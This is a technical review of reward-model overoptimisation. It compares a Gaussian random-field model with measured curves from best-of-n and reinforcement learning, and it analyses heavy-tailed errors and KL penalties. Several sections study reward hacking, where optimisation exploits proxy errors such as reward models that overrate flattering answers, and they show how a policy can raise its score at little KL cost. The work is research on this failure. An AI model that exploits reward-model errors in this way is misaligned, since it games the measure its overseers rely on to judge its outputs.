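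The theorem concerns a sequence of isotropic Gaussian random functions of increasing dimension. Benning and Döring divide the covariance by the number of dimensions, N, to keep the total slope from growing. As N grows, the function's value at any fixed point approaches the mean, but the steepness does not vanish, so a search that follows the slope can still reach values away from the mean. They prove that the value after any fixed number of steps converges in probability to a constant. This constant depends on the method and on the mean and covariance of the field, but not on which function was drawn. For stationary fields and ordinary gradient descent, it also doesn't depend on the starting point, as long as that point is chosen independently of the function. The limiting curve can in principle be computed, but the computation required grows with the sixth power of the number of steps.

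They illustrate this with a network of about 2.3 million weights, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They ran each of three optimiser settings from ten random starts, and the ten training curves for each setting nearly coincided.

If V and W are independent stationary isotropic Gaussian fields, their sum, the proxy, is too, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem does not directly cover the gold reward, because the proxy determines the path along which the gold reward is evaluated. The extension is simple when the correlation lengths are equal. The gold reward is then b·U + R, and under the same scaling the variance of R at the chosen point is proportional to 1/N. As N grows, the gold curve therefore approaches b times the proxy curve. Two reward models with unrelated errors but the same statistics would produce practically the same proxy and gold curves.

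So repeatable overoptimisation curves are not evidence of a systematic flaw that all the reward models share. Large differences between runs, however, would suggest that a few directions dominate the reward model, contrary to isotropy. Benning and Döring give the example of a function that varies along only one direction. Its values along the optimisation path can depend heavily on the starting point, however many dimensions the space has. The theorem fixes the number of steps before letting the dimension grow, so it doesn't establish what happens in very long runs.

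### The best temperature for a noisy optimum

A result from physics seems to contradict the claim that one should maximise the proxy fully when the correlation lengths are equal. A spin glass is a system of many units, called spins, each either up or down, with random interactions between them. Its ground state is the configuration with the lowest energy. In *Retrieving the ground state of spin glasses using thermal noise*, Nishimura, Nishimori and colleagues (2016) asked how best to recover the ground state when one knows the interactions only with added Gaussian noise. Their motivation was quantum annealing hardware, which cannot set interactions precisely.

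In this report's terms, V is minus the true energy and U is minus the noisy energy. At temperature T, a configuration has a probability proportional to exp(U/T). This is exponential tilting from a uniform starting policy, with T as the penalty strength λ. Zero temperature means maximising the proxy completely, and a higher temperature means weaker optimisation. Nishimura and colleagues took each spin's average direction at temperature T and compared the resulting configuration with the true ground state. They simulated ladder-shaped systems of 100,000 spins and stacked ladders of 10,000, each with 400 random draws of the interactions and the noise. The match was best at a temperature above zero for every combination of interaction strength and noise they tried.

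An approximate calculation for a system in which every spin interacts with every other gives a best temperature of σ² + γ², where σ² is the variance of the original interactions and γ² is the variance of the noise. The formula is wrong when there is no noise, because it gives σ² when the best temperature is zero. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the approximation.

The result is compatible with E[V(x*)] = b·E[U(x*)] because Nishimura and colleagues measured how many spins differ from the true ground state, whereas the equation concerns the value of the chosen configuration. Suppose that, given the noisy data, the true ground state of a three-spin system is equally likely to be up-up-down, up-down-up or down-up-up. Choosing one of these gives an average of 1.33 wrong spins. Taking the more likely direction for each spin gives up-up-up, which always has one wrong spin, so it is never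 the ground state and may have a high energy. They caution that a configuration closer to the ground state does not necessarily have a lower energy, and that their conclusion may not hold if the aim is to minimise energy.

A second difference is that the original interactions in their ladder simulations had a mean of 1. The best prediction of a true interaction then lies between its noisy value and 1. Moving the noisy values towards 1 changes the relative strengths of the interactions, and may change which configuration has the lowest expected true energy. With a mean of zero, the correction multiplies every interaction by the same factor b, so the configuration with the lowest noisy energy also has the lowest expected true energy.

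Configurations that are far apart can have nearly the same value. *Spin glass phase at zero temperature in the Edwards-Anderson model* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a small random change in the interactions produces a ground state that disagrees with the old one on about half of the spins, as two unrelated configurations would. The change needed becomes smaller as the system grows. *Parisi formula, disorder chaos and fluctuation for the ground state energy* (2015) proves a similar sensitivity for spin glasses on a sphere, which Benning identifies as isotropic Gaussian fields. One reason is that such systems have many nearly optimal configurations that are far apart, as *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* (2009) shows for the model in which all spins interact.

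Suppose the interactions have mean zero and we add noise with 1% of their variance. Then σ_V/σ_U is 0.995. In a large system, the noisy optimum may still have, on average, 99.5% of the true optimum's value, even if the two optima have little in common.

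## Do measured overoptimisation curves follow the predictions?

If gold rewards are normally distributed, the random-field model predicts that the average gold reward under best-of-n rises almost linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence, and never falls. Gao and colleagues measured this relation in 2022, and two later groups repeated the experiment with other models.

### The curves from 2022

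The starting policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and each learned from 90,000 comparisons. The labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score, so they contained no annotator noise. Gao and colleagues tried various formulas for the gold reward R and settled on two:

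best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between proxies. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak lies at 6 nats, or about 1,100 samples, the whole gain disappears only at 24 nats, or about 70 billion samples. In practice, best-of-n runs therefore reach the start of the decline but rarely its end. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak.

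Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, before drawing up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. The new points lay close to the predicted curve.

For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, with β falling as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of all sizes, and only β fell. More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

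These formulas summarise the data and have no derivation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of gold reward, it uses how often GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answers. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in K, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Such data show that the curve rises and then falls, but not which equation describes it.

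### The early rise

The random-field model accounts for the first part of these curves, but so does almost any other model. Suppose exponential tilting multiplies each output's probability by exp(tU) for a small number t. To first order, the average gold reward rises by t times the covariance of U and V, and the KL divergence is t²σ_U²/2. Eliminating t gives

E[V] ≈ ρ σ_V √(2K),

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward under the starting policy. The derivation needs bounded scores, but it doesn't need normal errors, independence or isotropy. Any proxy with a positive correlation produces a gold reward that at first rises linearly with d. An early rise is therefore very weak evidence for the random-field model.

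The model also predicts that the line of gold reward against d continues at the same slope. For best-of-n with normal rewards, the gold reward divided by d, in units of ρσ_V, increases slightly from 1.28 at 2 samples to 1.36 at a million. Researchers can measure ρ on ordinary samples before any optimisation, use it to predict the whole curve, and then see where the measured curve deviates from the prediction.

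The reinforcement-learning formula does not reliably describe the early rise. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which would put the gold reward above the σ_V√(2K) ceiling, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails there. A variant with a finite slope extrapolated worse. At d = 1, log d is zero, so the formula gives a gold reward of α. If α is the same for all proxy sizes, then proxies with 3 million and 3 billion parameters yield the same gold reward at 1 nat, whereas in the random-field model the more accurate proxy should yield a higher gold reward from the start.

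### The decline

Fitting d(α − βd) to the random-field model's best-of-n curve gives a β slightly below zero, because the curve bends very slightly upwards. The measured β for gold reward was positive. That alone could just mean that the gold reward isn't normally distributed, since the curve flattens if excellent responses are rarer than a normal distribution implies. But the measured curve also fell, which the random-field model excludes whatever the distribution of V. The fall therefore rules out the model for these proxies, at least at high scores.

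Even the proxy scores deviate a little from the predictions. Under best-of-n, they curved slightly downwards when plotted against d, and a straight line fitted them poorly. This is most likely because the highest scores are less extreme than a normal distribution would produce.

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, but the gold reward at that divergence did not measurably improve. If the error and the gold reward had equal correlation lengths, expected gold reward would be a fixed share of expected proxy reward, so the gold reward should have risen too. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

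The random-field model fits the comparison between reinforcement learning and best-of-n better. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same proxy reward, and at equal proxy reward it initially yielded less gold reward. By analogy with climbing, the model predicts such a deficit if the error has the shorter correlation length. Later in training, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of gold reward than best-of-n, but the model's curves have no peaks to compare with this result.

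Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, where a rule such as "longer answers are better" may stop being true. Their curves are consistent with that explanation, but the responses that caused the decline can't be identified from average rewards.

### How much gold reward can M comparisons buy?

Aouad and colleagues tried to explain how the achievable gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Their theory combines the KL ceiling with the limit set by M comparisons, where p is again the fraction of responses relevant to a prompt:

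gold reward ≤ σ_V √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

They also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and chooses the highest-ranked one. The result is roughly σ_V√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because the logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when M is large. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they win gives the same result once M is large enough.

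In practice, the KL divergence should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A smaller KL budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one adds no gold reward. The excess does no harm, because in this theory the proxy is the best prediction of gold reward from the data. The theory therefore predicts that gold reward rises and then stays level. The random-field model also predicts no decline.

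Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model and models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A separate 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts, which gave 300 non-overlapping pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n for various n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward on each curve. In other runs they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting over the same pool.

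For each setting, they fitted a + b·f(M) to the peak rewards of ten proxies, trying four functions f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
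| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Fits to √log M had R² values of 0.970 to 0.992 with exact labels and 0.947 to 0.963 with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising a learned reward closely resembles the simple task of choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons.

### Does the fit support independent Gaussians?

The fits clearly reject growth proportional to √M or M. Either would put most of the improvement at the upper end of the range, whereas the measured returns diminished quickly. The data don't establish that growth follows √log M rather than log M. For the 0.6B proxy, a paired test found no difference between the two with exact labels, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better.

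The two forms are probably hard to tell apart. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and √log M is nearly linear in log M over that range. For ten values of M spaced as in the experiment, a linear function of log M fits √log M with an R² of 0.998, and small irregularities in the measured peaks can hide the remaining difference.

The theory also predicts √log(pM) rather than √log M, and p is unknown. Multiplying M by a constant changes only the intercept a in a log M fit, but it changes the shape of the curve in a √log M fit. Counting prompts instead of comparisons, for example, would divide M by 300 and give a different fit. With at most 8,192 samples, best-of-n also can't exceed 8.0 nats. If the upper limit is taken as the law, the data limit stays below this KL limit up to M = 300,000 only if p is below about 0.5%. Otherwise the peak should stop improving somewhere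 within the tested range.

In the experiment, the number of prompts and the number of weight updates grew along with M. The proxy was trained on two prompts with one update at M = 600, and on 1,000 prompts with 500 updates at M = 300,000. The curve may therefore partly reflect the benefit of more varied prompts or longer training. Gao and colleagues found that repeating data did not help, which is evidence against training length as the explanation, but they used a different model and only 2,000 comparisons.

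A more basic difficulty is that the test prompts were new. If the gold rewards of different responses were independent, comparisons among the training responses would contain no information about any test response, and the expected gold reward from selection would be zero. The proxies did improve the test responses, so similar responses must have related rewards. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well data generalise across prompts. But p represents generalisation as the reuse of identical responses, and there is little such reuse when the answers are freshly drawn for 128 new prompts. A random field with a correlation length represents generalisation more naturally, because a comparison then also gives information about nearby responses.

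The gold scores weren't normally distributed either. For four test prompts examined closely, the distributions were all skewed towards low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, so exceptionally good responses were rarer than exceptionally bad ones. The fit holds despite this, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on the Gaussian assumption and is therefore weaker evidence for Gaussian rewards in particular.

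Fitting only the peaks ignores the shape of the curves, since a gold reward that collapses after its peak gives the same data point as one that stays level. Aouad and colleagues plot whole curves for four amounts of data but fit no formula to them, so the decline remains unexplained. The peaks also have a simpler possible explanation. In the random-field model, the gold reward after a fixed number of samples is proportional to ρ, the correlation between proxy and gold reward. If ρ increases with log M, so does the gold reward, even if the set of responses is not limited. The experiment produced both scores for about a million test responses, enough to calculate ρ for every proxy and compare the predicted curve with the measured one at every n.

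### Other shapes

The average curve can hide variety among proxies. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse best-of-n through a response's rank q, as in the derivation of the KL divergence. If g(q) is the average gold reward at rank q, the expected gold reward is the average of g weighted by n·qⁿ⁻¹:

∫ g(q) · n qⁿ⁻¹ dq, from q = 0 to 1.

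As n grows, best-of-n puts more weight on the top proxy ranks, so the gold-reward curve is a smoothed version of g. In one example, g(q) is proportional to q¹²(1 − q), so the gold reward is highest at the 92nd percentile of the proxy score and zero at the very top. The gold reward from best-of-n then peaks at about 12 samples, and the whole gain disappears as n increases further.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes by the slope of g at the two ends of the ranking.

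| Slope of g among the lowest scores | Slope of g among the highest scores | Gold reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Rises throughout |
| Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Down | Down | Falls from the start |

In the random-field model, g slopes upwards everywhere, so only the first shape can occur. If the gold reward and the error are jointly normal but correlated, g can also slope downwards everywhere, which gives the last shape. Neither case can produce the two shapes with a turn.

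A bounded gold reward can turn more than once, contrary to the proof they claim. With g(q) = q − q¹⁰ + 0.5q¹⁰⁰, the gold reward rises from 0.41 with one sample to 0.53 with three, falls to 0.31 with 50, and rises again to 0.46 with 1,000. According to the table, it should rise throughout, because g slopes upwards at both ends. Their claim does hold in a weaker form, since the best-of-n curve has no more turns than g. A proxy that misjudges one band of scores but ranks the very best responses correctly can therefore produce a temporary dip, so a developer who stops at the first decline would sometimes stop too early.

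The experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters and a gold reward model called AlpacaRM, trained on human preferences. The proxies' training sets contained 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with either exact labels or 25% label noise, and each setting had four random seeds. Khalaf and colleagues then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

The familiar rise and fall in gold reward appeared even with exact labels, and was more pronounced with noisy labels and smaller datasets. In some runs the gold reward fell from the start. In others, with noisy labels and 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, it fell or stayed level over small and medium n and then rose suddenly. The paper calls this pattern "reward grokking" and does not explain it.

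The immediate declines are somewhat suspect because they mean that choosing the higher-scoring of two responses gives a worse result on average than choosing at random. Random errors in a quarter of the labels should weaken what a proxy learns, not reverse it. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with a large dataset the errors may appear early on, but this doesn't explain why more data would make a proxy worse than chance. Gao and colleagues also found that more data helps. Khalaf and colleagues used very small proxies, which may explain the declines, or training may have failed in individual runs.

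In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They set the proxy equal to the gold reward for most and reversed the order among those at the top. The gold reward under best-of-n eventually fell even in the mildest version, where only the top 5% were reversed and the proxy matched the gold reward on the other 95%.

### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

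Using a reward model as the gold standard hides part of the error. Let H be the reward that people would assign after careful consideration. The error that matters in practice is

U − H = (U − V) + (V − H),

and experiments with a synthetic gold reward measure only the first bracket. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate confident or flattering answers, that shared mistake never appears as overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that correlation between reward models could make the synthetic setting unrepresentative. All their reward models used the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues took the gold model and the proxies from different model families, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't exclude them.

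The gold model can also be wrong where the proxy is right. In the riddle about holes and water, it scored the pothole above the expected answer, the sponge. Strong optimisation produces unusual responses, and there is no reason to assume that a gold model scores these as reliably as ordinary ones. A measured decline might therefore overstate or understate how much worse the responses become for people.

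Another limitation is that most of the newer experiments didn't train a policy. Aouad and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed policy had already written. Tilting over a pool of 8,192 responses can't produce a response outside the pool, and the KL divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. Their results therefore provide evidence about the predictions for sampling, but hardly any about those for climbing.

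### Curves measured against correct answers

On mathematics and reasoning problems, a known solution can replace the gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) counted a response as good only if it gave the correct answer. They drew up to 512 responses per problem from a 3-billion-parameter language model and chose among them with OASST, a general-purpose reward model.

In the random-field model, let V be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let the error be normal and independent of correctness. The odds that a response with score u is correct are then the starting policy's odds multiplied by exp((2u − 1)/2σ_W²), which increases without limit as u rises. The model therefore predicts that accuracy keeps rising with n and approaches 100% on every problem that the policy sometimes solves.

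Instead, accuracy rose and then fell on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

With 512 samples, the KL divergence is 5.2 nats, well within the range that Gao and colleagues studied. On GSM8K, two other small reward models also produced a rise followed by a fall. These results show that the decline isn't an artefact of using a neural network as the gold standard.

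It is less certain how much these results reflect reasoning. The instructions asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues describe a response that the reward model ranked near the top despite faulty algebra and a missing answer line. Many questions in BigBench-Hard are multiple-choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is probably below chance. Many of the selected responses may have been long explanations without an answer that the grader could read. If so, part of the decline occurred because the reward model did not account for the requested format, and grading the same responses by hand would show how large that part is. Such an error would still contradict the random-field model, because the error's size and sign would depend on whether the response was correct and how it was written.

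## Are reward-model errors light-tailed, as the random-field model assumes?

The random-field model can't produce the fall in gold reward seen in experiments, because its errors are normally distributed and independent of the gold reward. With a distribution that makes extreme errors common enough, the gold reward under best-of-n rises and then falls, even if the errors are still independent of it.

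### Why a heavy tail reverses the prediction

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive number s,

exp(s·x) · P(W > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

A distribution of errors W is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Fewer than 1% of normal errors that are more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. A power law with P(W > x) proportional to 1/x³ is heavy-tailed. Under this law, 51% of errors above 4 are also above 5, and the same percentage of errors above 40 are also above 50.

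Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, compare how gold reward and error can add up to a high score. If both are standard normal, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to consist of 3 and 3 than of 6 and 0. If both instead have heavy-tailed densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), a score of 100 is about 60 times more likely to consist of 100 and 0 than of 50 and 50. In the heavy-tailed case, one part accounts for almost the whole score, and if the error has the heavier tail, that part is almost certainly the error.

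If errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score gives almost no information about the gold reward. Suppose the error's density falls as 1/w⁴ and a response scores 200. An error of 198 is only 8% likelier than one of 202, so the score barely raises the odds of a gold reward of 2 over one of −2. At very high scores, the expected gold reward therefore returns to the starting policy's average.

For a numerical comparison, suppose V is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The heavy-tailed error follows a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to that standard deviation.

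| Proxy score | Expected gold reward, normal error | Expected gold reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, expected gold reward peaks at a score of about 3. One response in 60 scores higher than that and one in 900 scores above 6, so best-of-n with a thousand samples would be well past the peak.

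Thomas and Kwa prove a general version. Suppose the gold reward V and the error W are independent, and let U = V + W be the proxy reward. Suppose also that W is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that the sum of two independent draws exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single draw does. If W's tail is also heavier than V's by more than a linear factor, then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V] as the threshold t rises. If W's tail is instead lighter than exponential and V has no upper limit, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit.

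*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a gold reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. With power-law error, the average gold reward of the selected outputs rises as the selection threshold increases, then falls back to one half, its level without selection. With exponentially distributed error, the borderline case, it rises and then stays level, because raising an already high threshold reduces every output's chance of passing by the same factor. For log-normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations suggest a second rise after the fall, though they doubt the calculations' reliability. Any such rise must be temporary, since log-normal error is subexponential and Thomas and Kwa's theorem applies.

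### What happens to a KL penalty

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy near outputs that the reward model scores reliably. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the scores of the starting policy's outputs are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, because there are then policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

To construct it, choose a high score t, raise the probability of exceeding t to c/t, and scale down the probability of everything else. The average score rises by at least about c. The cost is roughly

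(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)],

which goes to zero as t increases. Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 to the average score and costs 0.15 nats. Doing the same with scores above a million, and raising their probability to one in 100,000, adds 15 for only 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normal, 0.15 nats could add at most 0.55 standard deviations.

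A light-tailed gold reward can't rise with the score, because its upper bound, σ_V√(2K) in the normal case, goes to zero as K does. This part of the argument holds even if the error depends on the gold reward. Exponential tilting also fails for heavy-tailed scores, because the average of exp(U/λ) is infinite however strong the penalty λ is, so the penalised problem has no optimal policy.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the gold reward could still rise. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent, and the gold reward is unbounded, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

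Measuring distance by chi-squared divergence can close the loophole. In a later comment on the 2023 post, one of its authors cites a proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that limiting this divergence bounds the gap between proxy and true reward, provided the two have a minimum correlation. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of its logarithm. It is about 100,000 in the example where the average logarithm is 0.15 nats. According to the same comment, the policy must stay close to its starting point under this limit, so the method is probably useful only if the starting policy is already capable.

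Best-of-n can't exploit the loophole as severely, because it makes no response more than n times as probable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for tails that fall about as fast as exp(−x^θ), the expected score grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). The bound doesn't cover power-law tails, and it limits only the score, so the gold reward can still fall back to its starting level.

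### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and responses written by Llama 7B-chat. They also ran a search that repeatedly replaced tokens to raise the score Starling gave.

| Reward model | Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Roughly normal |
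| Starling 7B | 30,000 random sequences | Heavier-tailed than normal, otherwise unclear |
| Starling 7B | 16,000 Llama responses | Roughly normal, skewed towards low scores |
| Starling 7B | Sequences found by search | At most 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama |

The Llama responses matter most, because developers start optimisation from a language model and not from random text. The search also found nothing that a policy could exploit cheaply. Llama would produce the best sequence with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1% of the time would pay 13.35 nats and gain about 0.019 in average score. (The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

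More recent work, covering more prompts and models, also finds light upper tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the bulk of the score distribution is often skewed, but that the upper tail closely follows a normal curve. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the scores for each prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions, which is also light-tailed.

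*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a heavy-tail index for each prompt to decide how hard to optimise, but this index isn't evidence of heavy-tailed reward. The paper's scores r lie between 0 and 1, and the index describes 1/(1 − r), which follows a power law even when r is uniformly distributed. The index measures how thinly the scores are spread just below the maximum.

### What a sample can show about outputs outside it

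A sample shows the shape of the error distribution only down to probabilities of about one in the sample size. Extrapolating further assumes that the rarest outputs follow the same curve as the less rare ones. Suppose one response in 100,000 had an error of 1,000 points. A sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of containing none of these responses, yet a policy could raise their share to 1% with a KL divergence of 0.06 nats and gain 10 points in average score. A search can reach much rarer outputs, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher-scoring ones.

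Even within the sampled range, estimates of tail shape are unreliable. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested the standard method, which fits a curve to the values above a high threshold and estimates a tail index. The index is positive for power laws, zero for normal and exponential tails, and negative for distributions with an upper limit. Zhou used toxicity scores instead of rewards, but the statistical problems are the same. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Scores expressed as probabilities gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which suggests very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and used a higher threshold, the indices lay between −0.18 and 0.

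Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index requires about 1,570 values above the threshold in each group, but the top 5% of 16,000 responses contains only 800. The Hill estimator, which Kwa and colleagues used, also depends on a reward model's arbitrary zero point, because adding a constant to every value changes the estimator's result in a finite sample.

An index of zero would not show that the errors are light-tailed, because log-normal distributions and densities such as exp(−√x) also have an index of zero, yet are heavy-tailed in the sense that the theorems require. Fitting the distribution of the maximum score has the same problem, since the maxima of normal and log-normal samples approach the same limiting shape.

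All these measurements concern the proxy reward U, but the random-field model makes an assumption about the error W = U − V, where V is the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed U strongly suggests a light-tailed W, because otherwise the heavy tails of W and V would have to cancel, which they consider unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate about how such cancellation could happen. If a few disastrous outputs give V a heavy negative tail but the proxy gives them ordinary scores, the error is hugely positive for those outputs, yet this is not visible in the distribution of U. Such an error also depends on V.

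### The dispute over independence

In the comments on Thomas and Kwa's post, one reviewer called it implausible that error and gold reward are independent. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy works in ordinary situations but fails in others. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial smiling faces. An expert's opinion of a research plan is informative unless the plan contains highly skilled manipulation. The reviewer didn't expect such errors to behave like random noise.

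The authors had already called independence a strong assumption that real cases violate. They defended it as a reasonable first approximation because some properties of a plan raise its rating by making it better, while others, such as an optimistic tone, raise the rating for no good reason. They also thought it more interesting to show that optimisation can fail even under independence, since others had analysed proxies that conflict with the goal. Thomas expected similar results under much weaker conditions, such as an error that is light-tailed at every level of gold reward.

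An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how little that condition guarantees. Let the gold reward V be standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2; otherwise it is zero. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every value of V, but the expected gold reward falls from 0.88 at a proxy score of 2 to 0.29 at a score of 4, because nearly all the high scores come from mediocre outputs with large errors. The paper gives the limit for extreme scores as zero, but it is actually 1, since the mediocre outputs closest to V = 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. With an independent normal error of the same size, the expected gold reward would instead grow without bound.

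Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, obtain a similar result for right and wrong answers. If both kinds have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, accuracy first rises and eventually falls to zero whenever right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

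n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

With a difference of 1 in the means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, this is about 23 samples.

Heavy-tailed error can do more damage when it depends on the gold reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that has mean zero and the same variance at every level of gold reward, but a slightly heavier tail for worse outputs. Selecting for high scores then drives the expected gold reward to minus infinity. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, where the gold reward can't be negative and large errors mostly affect poor outputs, the expected gold reward falls to zero, its minimum. They classify this as "strong" Goodhart, and independent heavy-tailed error with a light-tailed gold reward as "weak" Goodhart. They also find that the gold reward falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, but this holds only at equal score thresholds. If one instead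 keeps the top 1% of outputs, the expected gold reward falls from 1 to about 0.01 whichever tail the error has.

Kwa and colleagues infer from their measurements that dependence between the error and the gold reward caused the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, because light-tailed, independent error would have prevented it. They allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too. If the error is independent of the gold reward, a better response is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, so best-of-n can't do worse on average than choosing at random. A fall in gold reward below its starting level would therefore rule out independence, whatever the shape of the error's tail. In some of the runs by Khalaf and colleagues, gold reward began to fall with the first additional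 sample. Unless those declines are sampling noise, the error in those reward models depended on the gold reward.

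## Is the error equally large everywhere?

In the random-field model, the error has the same typical size at every output. But a reward model learns from particular outputs and should be most accurate near them. This makes the error uneven even if the gold reward has the same statistics everywhere, as an example with a single measurement shows.

### The error around one measurement

Let the gold reward V be a stationary isotropic Gaussian field with mean zero, variance 1 and squared-exponential covariance with correlation length ℓ. Suppose someone measures V at one point, without noise, and finds the value v. Let the proxy U be the posterior mean, the average of V over all functions that agree with the measurement, weighted by their probability. At distance r from the measured point,

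U = v · exp(−r²/2ℓ²).

The variance of the error W = U − V is one minus the squared correlation between the two points:

1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²).

The variance of the error is zero at the measured point, 0.22 half a correlation length away, 0.63 at one correlation length and 0.98 at two. The error is therefore not stationary, even though V is stationary. It is still isotropic in Benning's wider sense, with the measured point as the origin, but a second measurement elsewhere would break that symmetry.

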